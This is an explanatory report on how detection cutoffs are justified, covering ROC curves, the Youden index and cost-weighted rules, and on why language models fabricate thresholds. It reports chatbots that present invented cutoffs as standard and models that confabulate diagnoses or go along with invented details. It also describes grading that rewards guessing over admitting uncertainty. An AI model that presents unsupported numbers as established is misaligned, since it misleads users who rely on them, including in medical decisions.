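# Why language models fabricate numerical thresholds and how users come to trust them

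## What a detection threshold is and what justifies one

A detection threshold, or cutoff, is the measured value at which a case starts to count as positive instead of negative. Laboratories use cutoffs to read blood tests, banks to stop suspicious payments, and mail programs to catch spam. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan describe diagnostic problems of this sort in fields including health care, justice, manufacturing and the military. Many people now ask a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, where to set a cutoff, and the answer often contains an exact number.

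In a hypothetical exchange, a programmer who wants to remove duplicates from several thousand help articles asks a chatbot what similarity score makes two documents duplicates. The chatbot replies that the standard cutoff is 0.85 and that she can safely merge any pair above it. The score is most likely cosine similarity. To calculate it, a program called an embedding model converts each document into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow with a direction. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it is higher when their directions are closer, and identical texts score 1.

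A cutoff of 0.85 has precedent in *GSM-SEM* (2026), a framework for generating variants of benchmark questions, which filters near-duplicates at that value and describes it as widely recognized. Other papers from the same year use different values. *CREDENCE* (2026) treats two factual claims as redundant above 0.92. *A Geometric Profile of Semantic Information in Text* (2026) recommends 0.70 for ordinary prose, because distinct sentences in book chapters almost never reach 0.90, and calls its figure a compromise. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) measured how often pairs at each level of similarity were real duplicates, across 128,408 pairs of training and test items, and settled on 0.5 to 0.6. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined the code of nine such filters in shipped software and found cutoffs from 0.30 to 0.95. The redundancy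 filter in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, uses 0.95.

Part of the spread comes from the embedding model used to measure similarity. Talukder, Alam and Azim (2026), in *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software*, cite earlier measurements in which similarity scores shifted by up to 0.3 between embedding models, and they set a separate cutoff for each model. Part comes from the type of document. According to *SemHash-LLM* (2026), technical documents can share more wording than general web pages before a match means duplication. Part also comes from what the user wants to know. Frias's tests included two instructions to staff that were identical except that one was to withhold a study drug and the other was to administer it. The pair scored 0.96, so a cutoff that works for finding similar wording can fail completely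 for finding instructions with the same meaning.

### Measuring how well a cutoff works

Judging a cutoff requires some cases whose true status is known by other means. The reference standard is the best available way of establishing whether a case has the condition. For a tumor it might be a biopsy, and for the help articles it might be two editors who read both texts.

Against that standard, a test at a given cutoff has a sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, and a specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. If high scores point to the condition, raising the cutoff increases specificity but lowers sensitivity, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better measurement can reduce both missed cases and false alarms. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) noted that when a medical test gives a continuous score, the physician can move the cutoff to suit the goal.

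Frias tested whether five cutoffs taken from real software and guidance could tell texts that agreed from texts that reversed each other. The score was the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which coin-flipping gets 0.5. Across nine embedding set-ups and two versions of the task, no combination scored above 0.70, and the median was 0.525. The test sets were small, with ten pairs per cell, but a cutoff that shipped in working code clearly need not separate the two kinds of text.

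Prevalence is the share of the tested population that has the condition. It is easy to forget because it does not enter into sensitivity or specificity, but it strongly affects how likely an alarm is to be real.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a test's sensitivity on the vertical axis against its false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) on the horizontal axis for every possible cutoff. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the cutoff is so high that the test flags nobody, to the top right, where the cutoff is so low that the test flags everybody. The curve for a useless test follows the diagonal between these corners, while the curve for a good test bows toward the top left.

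The curve does not indicate which of its points to use. A common way to choose is the Youden index, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) explain in *Decision curve analysis revisited* that the cutoff with the largest Youden's J is the point on the ROC curve highest above the diagonal. The index is appealing because it requires no figure for prevalence and no opinion about which error is worse, but leaving these out is also its weakness.

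### A rule that includes prevalence and costs

A better rule starts from the two possible errors, misses and false alarms. Let p be the prevalence. The harm of a miss is how much worse off a true case is when the test overlooks it than when the test flags it, and the harm of a false alarm is how much worse off a non-case is when the test flags it than when it doesn't. If catching a disease early changes nothing for the patient, a miss does no harm and no cutoff is worth having.

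Now take everyone in the population with the same score x. The number of ill people among them is proportional to p times the frequency of x among the ill. The number of healthy people is proportional to (1 − p) times the frequency of x among the healthy. Leaving the whole group unflagged incurs the cost of a miss for each ill member, and flagging the whole group incurs the cost of a false alarm for each healthy member. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

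p × (frequency of x among the ill) × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (frequency of x among the healthy) × (cost of a false alarm)

The ratio of the two frequencies is the likelihood ratio: how many times more common the score is among the ill than among the healthy. Rearranging gives the rule:

**Flag the case when the likelihood ratio exceeds ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).**

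If the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, there is a single score at which it crosses this value, and that score is the best cutoff. (If the ratio rises and then falls, no single cutoff is best.)

The National Research Council's *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* (2005) reaches the same result by writing the total burden of errors as a function of the cutoff and setting the derivative to zero. Because the slope of the ROC curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio there, the best operating point is where the slope equals the right-hand side of the rule. In the council's example, early detection of a cancer adds half a year of life and a false positive takes away 0.05 years. With the same test and the same harms, the best cutoff changes with the prevalence of the cancer. At 10% prevalence the required slope is 0.90, and on the council's curve the best cutoff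 catches 80% of cases with 17% false alarms. At 1% prevalence the required slope is 9.9, and the best cutoff catches 42% of cases with 1% false alarms.

Clinical researchers use the rule. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* applied it to a measurement of liver stiffness and calculated a separate cutoff for each of six scenarios.

Physicians often meet the same reasoning in terms of probability. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their answer as

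threshold probability = 1 / (1 + B/H)

where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H the net harm of treating someone who does not. With B as the cost of a miss and H as the cost of a false alarm, this is the likelihood-ratio rule in another form: multiply the prior odds of disease by the likelihood ratio, and flag the case if the resulting probability passes the threshold. A threshold of 5%, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out, amounts to a judgment that an untreated disease is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

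*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extends the model by adding the option of ordering a test first. It derives two threshold probabilities of disease from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. The physician should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between the two. A volume from the National Academies Press gives the example of an exercise test that leaves the probability of disease at 0.98 if the result is abnormal and 0.76 if it is normal. The test isn't useful to a physician who would treat at 0.76, because either result leads to treatment.

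### One test with three cutoffs

A small artificial example shows how far the best cutoff can move. Suppose that scores among healthy people follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores among ill people follow the same curve with mean 2. The likelihood ratio at score x is then e^(2x − 2), and if K stands for the right-hand side of the rule, the best cutoff is

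x = 1 + ln(K) / 2

The Youden index is largest where the curves cross, at 1.0. Sensitivity and specificity there are both 84%, which sounds like a decent test.

At 1% prevalence and equal costs, K is 99 and the best cutoff is 3.30. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, K falls to 1.98 and the best cutoff is 1.34. For 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill, the three cutoffs give roughly these results:

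| Cutoff | Ill people flagged (of 100) | Healthy people flagged (of 9,900) | Share of flagged people who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (largest Youden index) | 84 | 1,571 | 5% |
| 1.34 (a miss costs 50 false alarms) | 74 | 890 | 8% |
| 3.30 (equal costs) | 10 | 5 | 67% |

At the Youden cutoff, about 19 of every 20 alarms are false, even though the test classifies 84% of each group correctly. Healthy people outnumber the ill by 99 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones.

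If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best cutoff, 3.30, produces about 95 errors in all, while flagging nobody would produce 100. The test is then hardly worth running on this population at any cutoff, and a confident "use 3.30" would hide that. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cutoff is 1.34. Using 1.0 instead raises the total harm by only about 9%, but using 3.30 roughly doubles it. Nobody can tell how much a wrong cutoff matters without knowing how bad each kind of error is.

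The Youden index (J) treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad only when prevalence is 50%, as Smits (2010) shows in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*. Youden's own paper, which Smits quotes, states that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives", and people often describe it that way. The index gives a percentage point of the ill the same weight as a percentage point of the healthy, and those are different numbers of people unless prevalence is 50%. At 1% prevalence, maximizing J treats one miss as being as bad as 99 false alarms. Smits allows that the index can suit a health system that screens a low-prevalence population, where a positive result only sends people to a doctor. It is harder to justify as a default, because the relative weight it gives the two errors changes with prevalence, while a physician's view of a missed cancer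 presumably does not.

Rousson and Zumbrunn show the effect on real data, using records of 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease, to predict death from coronary disease within 30 years. The cutoff that maximized the Youden index was a predicted risk of about 31%. For anyone whose balance of harms called for a much different threshold, using the Youden cutoff was worse than treating everybody or treating nobody.

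### What a complete cutoff includes

A cutoff is therefore incomplete, even when it is based on real data, unless it comes with a population, a purpose and a judgment about how much harm each kind of error does. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* (Zerenner, Manohar and colleagues, 2026) reports that published cutoffs for mild cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease range from 17 to 26 on the same 30-point test. The paper attributes this range to differences in populations and intended uses as well as to statistical uncertainty, so it makes little sense to ask which cutoff is the true one.

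In software too, measurements with the same name can differ. Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, compared three libraries' versions of "faithfulness", a score for how well a model's answer sticks to its source text. Using the same labeled answers, statistical method and 80% confidence level, they got cutoffs of 0.54, 0.41 and 0.40. They recommend starting with the risks of the application and the errors its owners will tolerate before turning to statistics.

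Choosing a cutoff requires judging how harmful each kind of error is, and no dataset supplies that judgment. Rousson and Zumbrunn call the balance of harms typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. Djulbegovic and colleagues calculated how high the risk of another clot must be to justify keeping a patient on blood thinners after a clot. The answer ranged from 0.3% to 5.9% as they changed only how bad a major bleed was relative to a clot. Such value judgments can legitimately inform a cutoff, but they have to be judgments that someone actually holds. Smits adds that any cutoff in use is optimal for some ratio of harms, so a cutoff stated without that ratio is very hard to refute and gives the reader very little information.

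For the programmer with the help articles, a complete answer would name the embedding model and describe the documents used to measure the cutoff. It would also state how common duplicates were among the pairs and how much worse it is to delete a distinct article than to keep a repeat. *CREDENCE* supplies some of this information for its cutoff of 0.92. It names the embedding model and the dataset and shows what happens at neighboring values, but it compares the two kinds of error without putting numbers on them.

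Smits concludes that a test in early development doesn't need a cutoff, when nobody has yet settled the prevalence of the condition or the consequences of errors. Researchers can report how well the score separates the groups overall, for instance by the area under the ROC curve, and choose a cutoff later.

### How a language model is made, and three terms for its answers

A language model begins as a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the tokens that actually follow. To write, the system picks a token from its predictions, adds it to the text and repeats. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) stresses that prediction and writing are two uses of one model with different requirements. A good predictor should list "sandwich" among the likely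 words after "tuna", regardless of what the writer ate for lunch.

Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant. In instruction tuning, they train it further on requests paired with suitable replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, another model trained on people's preferences, or an automatic check against a known solution.

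OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. Its example is a chatbot that gave three different wrong titles for one researcher's dissertation. For cutoffs, the definition also has to cover unsupported statements. A cutoff of 0.85 is probably right for some collection of documents and some weighting of false positives against missed detections, but a chatbot has no basis for calling it the standard.

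Abstention means declining to give an answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A model asked for a cutoff can also abstain from giving a number by saying that no general value exists and that the choice depends on the user's own data, which is much more useful than "I don't know".

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Later training can damage calibration. Vempala argues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that penalizing "I don't know" as heavily as an error during training destroys calibration and encourages confident guessing. A confident answer can therefore be wrong, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer isn't necessarily a random guess. Models also reproduce common human misconceptions, so a baseless cutoff may be one that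 people were already repeating.

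## When a threshold counts as fabricated

A fabricated threshold is a specific cutoff that a person or a model presents as resting on data or authority when it rests on neither. A cutoff rests on data if someone tested it on cases whose true status was known, and on authority if a body entitled to set it chose it. For example, the European Commission recommends that drug labels call a side effect rare if it affects up to 1 in 1,000 people, according to VUMC News' *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic* (2026). No experiment could show that 1 in 1,000 is the right cutoff, and the Commission doesn't need one, because the aim is for all labels to use "rare" in the same way.

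The definition depends on the claim and the record behind it, so an outsider can apply it without knowing how the model produced the number. If a model's guess happens to match a published cutoff, the model has therefore not fabricated a threshold, even if the same process would produce a baseless number for the next question. A fabricated threshold can also work well by luck.

The chatbot's answer to the programmer with the help articles narrowly fails this test. The chatbot would have reported a convention accurately if it had said that some published filters use 0.85. Instead, it called 0.85 the standard, although filters differ widely, and promised that merging would be safe, although nobody had tried that value on her articles.

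### What does not count

A fabricated threshold differs from a misremembered one in that there is no correct value to look up. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) gives an example of a misremembered figure from economic data, where a model might put Philippine growth for 2024 at 6% when the World Bank's figure is 5.7%. *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification* could count both kinds of error because medicine has a standard catalogue of clinical features, each with an identifier. Of 117 terms ChatGPT-4o produced from patient images, 67 had the wrong identifier and 40 were not in the catalogue. There is no such catalogue of cutoffs, so someone who searches the literature for a cutoff and finds nothing may have missed it.

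A guess is also honest if it is labelled as one. If the model writes "Start at 0.8, which is only my guess, and read fifty pairs on either side of it", the programmer has a number and knows how much to trust it.

Placeholder defaults are common in code because a filter often can't run without a value. A 0.5 in a settings file doesn't imply any evidence until someone describes it as recommended or optimal. Some developers document their defaults well. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which presents a method for scoring language models, states that its default thresholds suit evaluations with about 5,000 samples that aim to detect differences of about 0.02, and explains how to derive other values. Later tests can also support a default. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) tested a system that offers help unprompted when its estimate that help is needed passes 0.5.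 The paper measured performance by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are real. Choosing the best threshold for each run after the fact improved F1 by at most 1.5 points out of 100, so 0.5 was a good choice for that system.

An open convention is a threshold that people use and admit they chose, such as the rule that a result is statistically significant when its p-value falls below 0.05. Models don't always treat such thresholds as conventions. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude treat 0.05 and 0.10 as sharp boundaries when they interpret results. Even if every threshold is in some sense invented, a reader can argue with an open convention much more easily than with a number presented with a false account of its origin.

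### Made-up metrics and performance figures

A fabricated threshold is often supported by a made-up metric, which is a named score with no procedure for measuring it. Suppose a chatbot tells the programmer to merge articles with a "semantic redundancy index" above 7, but no formula for the index exists. The cutoff can't be right or wrong, because nobody can calculate the score.

Models readily accept a made-up measurement that a user mentions. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 medical queries, each containing one invented detail, such as a lab test called "serum neurostatin". The models elaborated on the invented details in 50% to 82% of cases, according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*. But the researchers supplied the false names, so the result doesn't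 show how often a model would invent one on its own.

A made-up performance figure, such as "92% sensitivity", implies that somebody applied the test to true cases and counted how many it caught. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports that a system answering questions about research papers produced performance metrics and percentage differences that the papers did not support. The experts who examined its answers rarely noticed even invented citations, and one caught an error only because it involved their own name, a clue that an invented percentage does not offer.

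### Three kinds of question

Whether a number is a good answer depends on what the field has settled.

If an established cutoff exists, the model should give it, along with who set it and what it is for. Someone who asks what "rare" means on a European drug label should get 1 in 1,000.

If several cutoffs compete, the correct answer gives the main ones and explains why they differ. The word "rare" on its own has competing cutoffs. VUMC News contrasts the drug-label rule with the US National Institutes of Health's definition of a rare disease, which is one that affects fewer than 200,000 Americans at one time, or less than 1 person in 1,650. Mild cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease also has competing published cutoffs. A chatbot that gives only one of these values has not fabricated it, but has wrongly implied that the matter is settled. It can still recommend one if it knows what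 the user needs it for.

If no cutoff exists, the correct answer is "there is no validated cutoff", preferably followed by how to derive one. This is a claim about the world and can be false, as it would be for "rare" side effects on European drug labels, where the term has a defined cutoff. "I don't know" is an abstention because it describes only the speaker's own knowledge. A grader who treats the two replies as the same will mark a correct answer as a failure to answer.

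For *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025) sent 726,000 requests to three older GPT models, asking for the lower and upper limits of normal for a range of laboratory tests. They told the models to output only the two limits and the unit. In a few replies, the models declined and gave good reasons. The reasons included that ranges for prostate-specific antigen are not well established in women, and that limits for angiotensin-converting enzyme depend on the assay and the laboratory. The study excluded these replies, along with thousands of others, for breaking the required format. That made sense for a study of how consistent the numbers were, but it removed some of the best answers from the analysis.

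Some models fabricate answers even when told they can decline. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species names and told them they could answer "NA" for unknown species. About a third of the answers still assigned the invented species to a category. The rate ranged from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst.

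### Hard cases

A chatbot may give a sensible rule of thumb without labeling it as one. If practitioners have used the value and found it useful, it has a weak basis, and the fault is that the chatbot didn't say so. If the value has no basis, giving it as a bare number in answer to "what is the cutoff?" counts as fabrication, because the question assumes that a cutoff exists and the number confirms that assumption. The two replies may be identical, so a grader has to check the record for evidence that practitioners have used the value.

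A number copied from one weak study is not fabricated, because a reader can trace it and see how weak the study is. It becomes misleading when the chatbot calls it "validated" or "established". Two studies give reason to expect this. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how much weight models give to competing sources, and found that adding impossible statistics to a claim increased its weight about 74% as much as adding valid ones. Chin-Yee and a colleague compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original scientific texts, and found that most of the models generalized more broadly than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. A chatbot can therefore copy a cutoff accurately from a small study of one hospital's patients but leave out the study's warnings.

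The most difficult case is a real cutoff that someone has moved to a population on which nobody tested it. Sometimes the move does little harm. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, a threshold tuned on four language models lost an average of only 0.4 F1 points on a fifth. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of private information leaking between AI agents, an earlier project's cutoff of 0.72 gave an F1 of 0.85 on the new data, while a locally chosen 0.50 gave 0.92. (The paper reports that any value from 0.35 to just under 0.60 would have done equally well, a useful piece of candor about how little the exact figure matters.)

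Suppose researchers derived a cutoff of 26 in adults over 60, and a chatbot presents 26 as the tested cutoff for 30-year-olds. This should count as fabrication even though the number comes from research, because a cutoff is incomplete without its population and no evidence supports this one for 30-year-olds. It should not count if the chatbot says where 26 comes from and warns that nobody has tested it on younger adults. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, an audit of advice on heart failure, similarly counted a clinically meaningful statement as a hallucination if the chatbot had generalized it beyond the relevant patients.

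### What researchers have measured

No study appears to have counted invented cutoffs directly, so the evidence so far comes from related problems. Invented citations have received far more attention. *GhostCite* (2026) extracted 331,809 citations from model answers and found that 50.3% were invalid. A manual check of 400 of the invalid citations confirmed that 98% were fabricated. Researchers can check citations on this scale because databases list existing publications. To count invented cutoffs, they would need questions for which experts had confirmed that no cutoff exists, as well as some for which one does.

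*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026), the most relevant study, audited orthodontic advice by putting 100 questions to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, without web access. Forty-five questions contained something that does not exist. In 20 of them, the invention was the subject of the question. In the other 25, it was a detail in a realistic clinical question, such as a false bracket system listed among real ones or a fictitious index for skull X-rays. Because Allaf and Ozcan knew these things did not exist, they could count any substantial description of them as unsupported without asking experts to agree.

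Of the 500 answers, 449 contained at least one unsupported element by the loosest definition, which included citations that the checking software had failed to look up. A stricter definition reduced the number to 371. Most of the unsupported elements were citation problems. In 57 answers, a model described a nonexistent protocol at length without expressing doubt. The study classed 65 answers as capable of changing a treatment decision: those 57, one with outdated advice and seven with wrong numbers. The rate of such answers ranged from 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 16% for Llama 3.3, a gap too small to distinguish any two models reliably.

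All 57 fabricated protocols came from questions with a false premise, because the coding rules did not allow a protocol given in answer to an ordinary question to count as fabricated. The audit therefore shows that models often go along with an invention in the question, but it can't show how often they would invent a protocol unprompted. The paper warns against reading its figures as rates for ordinary use.

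The audit's findings on numerical claims are more relevant to thresholds. Software flagged 53 answers that made several numerical claims with few or no verifiable citations, and both authors then rated them without knowing which model had written them. They judged that 9 contained a wrong value, 36 were acceptable but unsourced, and 8 were unclear. Treating a missing source as proof of fabrication would therefore have been a mistake for most of these answers. One reason for rating a value wrong was that the model gave a single number for everyone when the true figure depends on the patient's age, the population or the index used. Fabricated thresholds typically have this fault, but the audit does not count scoring thresholds separately from forces, prevalence figures and other quantities.

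In *Hearsay*, a Carnegie Mellon study of what models do when evidence is missing, Vohra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a skin mole. Each prompt said that one image was attached, but none was. Most prompts also gave the patient's age, sex and race. The models supplied a diagnosis in 18% of 11,700 requests, according to the university's report, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026).

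The models differed widely around that average. GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis in roughly half of the requests that described a patient, while Gemini almost never did. Claude refused in nearly every case, but when a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", it named melanoma 94 times in 100. When Vohra changed the phrase to "skin lesion", Claude refused every time. A model can evidently pass a test with one wording and fail it with another, so any future count of invented cutoffs would have to allow for differences in wording. The 18% is also a poor guide to ordinary conversations because of the false statement about the attachment.

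In 62 of its 94 melanoma answers, Claude acknowledged in the written explanation that the image was missing but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. A program that read only that field would have received the diagnosis without the warning. The same could happen to a cutoff labelled as a guess if software extracts the number and discards the sentence around it.

Other studies address the question only indirectly. Meyer and colleagues found that the limits of normal changed when they repeated a request. The typical spread, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 26.5% for lower limits and 15.8% for upper ones, and it was much larger for tests that laboratories have not standardized. Such variation shows that a model is not reliably recalling one established figure, although a stable answer could still be invented. Paukstys (2026), in *A Multi-Analyst LLM Pipeline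 for Auditable Rule Discovery*, had four models read the documentation of 68 datasets and extract rules for detecting events such as seizures. A check for implausible thresholds flagged 51 of 649 rules, but it would have missed a baseless threshold of a believable size. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* found that only 2 of 11 studies had measured hallucination. One counted invented scores on a cognitive test, 3 from GPT-4 and 27 from LLaMA-2, but those were patients' results, not cutoffs.

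### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

Researchers disagree about what to call this behavior, and the usual word, "hallucination," varies in meaning. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) collected published definitions, one of which includes bias and plagiarism. *Benford's Curse* (2025) notes that "numerical hallucination" has no universally accepted definition and can cover anything from miscounting to fabricated values. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, uses "hallucination" for inaccurate output with no belief or intention behind it, which separates it from human lies and mistakes.

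Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, object to the metaphor of "hallucination" because a model does not misperceive anything, so the word misleads people about what causes the errors and how to fix them. They prefer "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt says that bullshit "need not be false" and that the bullshitter deceives people about what he is doing, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, explains that hard bullshit requires an attempt at this kind of deception, while soft bullshit is anything produced without regard for the truth. The term has caught on among philosophers, and *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes several papers that apply it to generated text.

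Frankfurt's account of bullshit fits a fabricated threshold well in one respect, because the value may be usable even though the reader is misled into thinking that somebody measured it or looked it up. "Hallucination" doesn't capture this, because it suggests seeing something false. Hicks and colleagues recommend "bullshit" partly as a way of predicting what models do, but indifference to truth does not predict that one model will reject 99.5% of invented microbes while another accepts 92%. A defender could reply that training produced those refusals without giving the model any concern for truth, but then the word no longer helps anyone predict when a model will make up a number.

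In a 2025 reply summarized in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Gunkel and Coghlan point out that "bullshit" attributes human qualities to a machine just as "hallucination" does. They accept metaphors and consider "hallucination" and "confabulation" more apt. In medicine, confabulation means filling a gap in memory with plausible material, without intending to deceive. Of the three terms, it probably best describes a fabricated threshold, because the user's question calls for a number, no number exists, and the model supplies one of the expected kind. Vohra also uses "confabulation" for the diagnoses made without images, where the patient's age, sex and race influenced which disease filled the gap.

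## Why models answer when no threshold is known

Two stages of training push a model toward giving numbers it has no basis for. Learning to predict text leaves it unable to tell many true statements from false ones, and the tests developers use to compare models rarely reward declining to answer. The wording of the question adds to the effect, because a person who asks "what is the cutoff?" assumes that one exists.

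### Errors from learning to predict text

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains the first stage by comparing writing with judging. A model that writes only valid statements must in effect be able to tell them from errors, so writing should be at least as hard as judging, a claim the paper's first theorem makes precise.

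Suppose that every plausible text is either valid or an error, and that the training text contains no errors at all. Now set the model a test in which half the items are valid texts from the same source as its training data and the other half are random errors. To turn the model into a judge, count an item as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. With V as the number of valid texts, the theorem is

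error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often texts above that probability occur in the source and how often the model writes them. Pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text, tends to make δ small. V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. When the judge accepts an error, the model writes that error with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice the error's 1/(2E) share of the test. The judge can also reject valid texts. Suppose the rejected texts make up 10% of the source, and so 5% of the test. About 10% of a calibrated model's writing must then also fall below the line. Nearly all of that 10% consists of errors, because there are few valid texts and each one below the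 line has a probability of at most 1/E.

The bound implies frequent errors only where it is hard to judge whether an answer is correct. Spelling follows patterns, so a model learns to recognize correct spelling and rarely misspells a word. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has no rule for picking the right date out of 365. OpenAI's preprint of the same work reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

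For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from how often each one appears in training. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthdays in a sample appear only once, roughly a fifth of further mentions will concern people who are not in the sample. A model that predicts text well must assign some probability to statements about those people, and it can only guess their birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* contained an earlier version of this result, without questions or abstentions. The newer version includes both, so adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the minimum error rate.

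In full, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, m is 364. With 100 million examples the two middle terms come to about 2 percentage points, so a 20% share of one-off facts gives a floor of about 18% for a calibrated model. With only a million examples they come to about 12 points, and the floor is much less informative.

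Cutoffs, like birthdays, vary in how often they appear in training text. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong because the text repeats it constantly, and the same is presumably true of the 0.05 convention for statistical significance. A cutoff for one laboratory's assay in one hospital's patients may appear in a single paper, much as an ordinary person's birthday may appear only in an obituary. Because each cutoff applies to a particular population and purpose, even a famous test can have dozens of them, most rarely reported. A model can then reproduce the test's name, scale and usual phrasing even if the relevant number appeared only once in its training text, or never.

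The theorem assumes that every possible answer is equally likely in advance, but cutoffs follow some patterns, so a model that has learned them will guess right more often than it would with birthdays. On a 30-point test, the term 2/m alone lowers the floor on the error rate by about 7 percentage points. The error rate can also be higher than the floor. Models are notorious for inventing article titles, even though real titles appear repeatedly on web pages and in reference lists. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks storing exact titles less reliably than a database does. A cutoff that several papers repeat could come out wrong for the same reason.

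The floor also applies only to a pretrained model. According to OpenAI's preprint, a system could avoid hallucination entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, but that would matter little to its users. Later training could in principle move a model in that direction, so the persistence of invented answers needs a second explanation.

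### Grading that rewards a guess

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for an answer that matches the key and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of matching scores 0.05 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this grading some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. OpenAI gives the extreme example of guessing someone's birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right and still scores better on average than "I don't know".

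A small penalty would be enough to change this. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is zero when L = p/(1 − p). For a guess with a 5% chance of being right, that is 1/19 of a point, the same ratio as in the treatment threshold of 5%. Grading without a penalty implies that a wrong cutoff does no more harm than no cutoff, which hardly anyone would accept for a medical test.

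This kind of grading can rank the less reliable model higher. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini would come first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

The same researchers checked how common such grading is in ten benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from four influential leaderboards. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair, as well as the expert-written Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that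 does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. Even on this test, a reply with an invented cutoff could therefore score higher than an honest refusal to give one.

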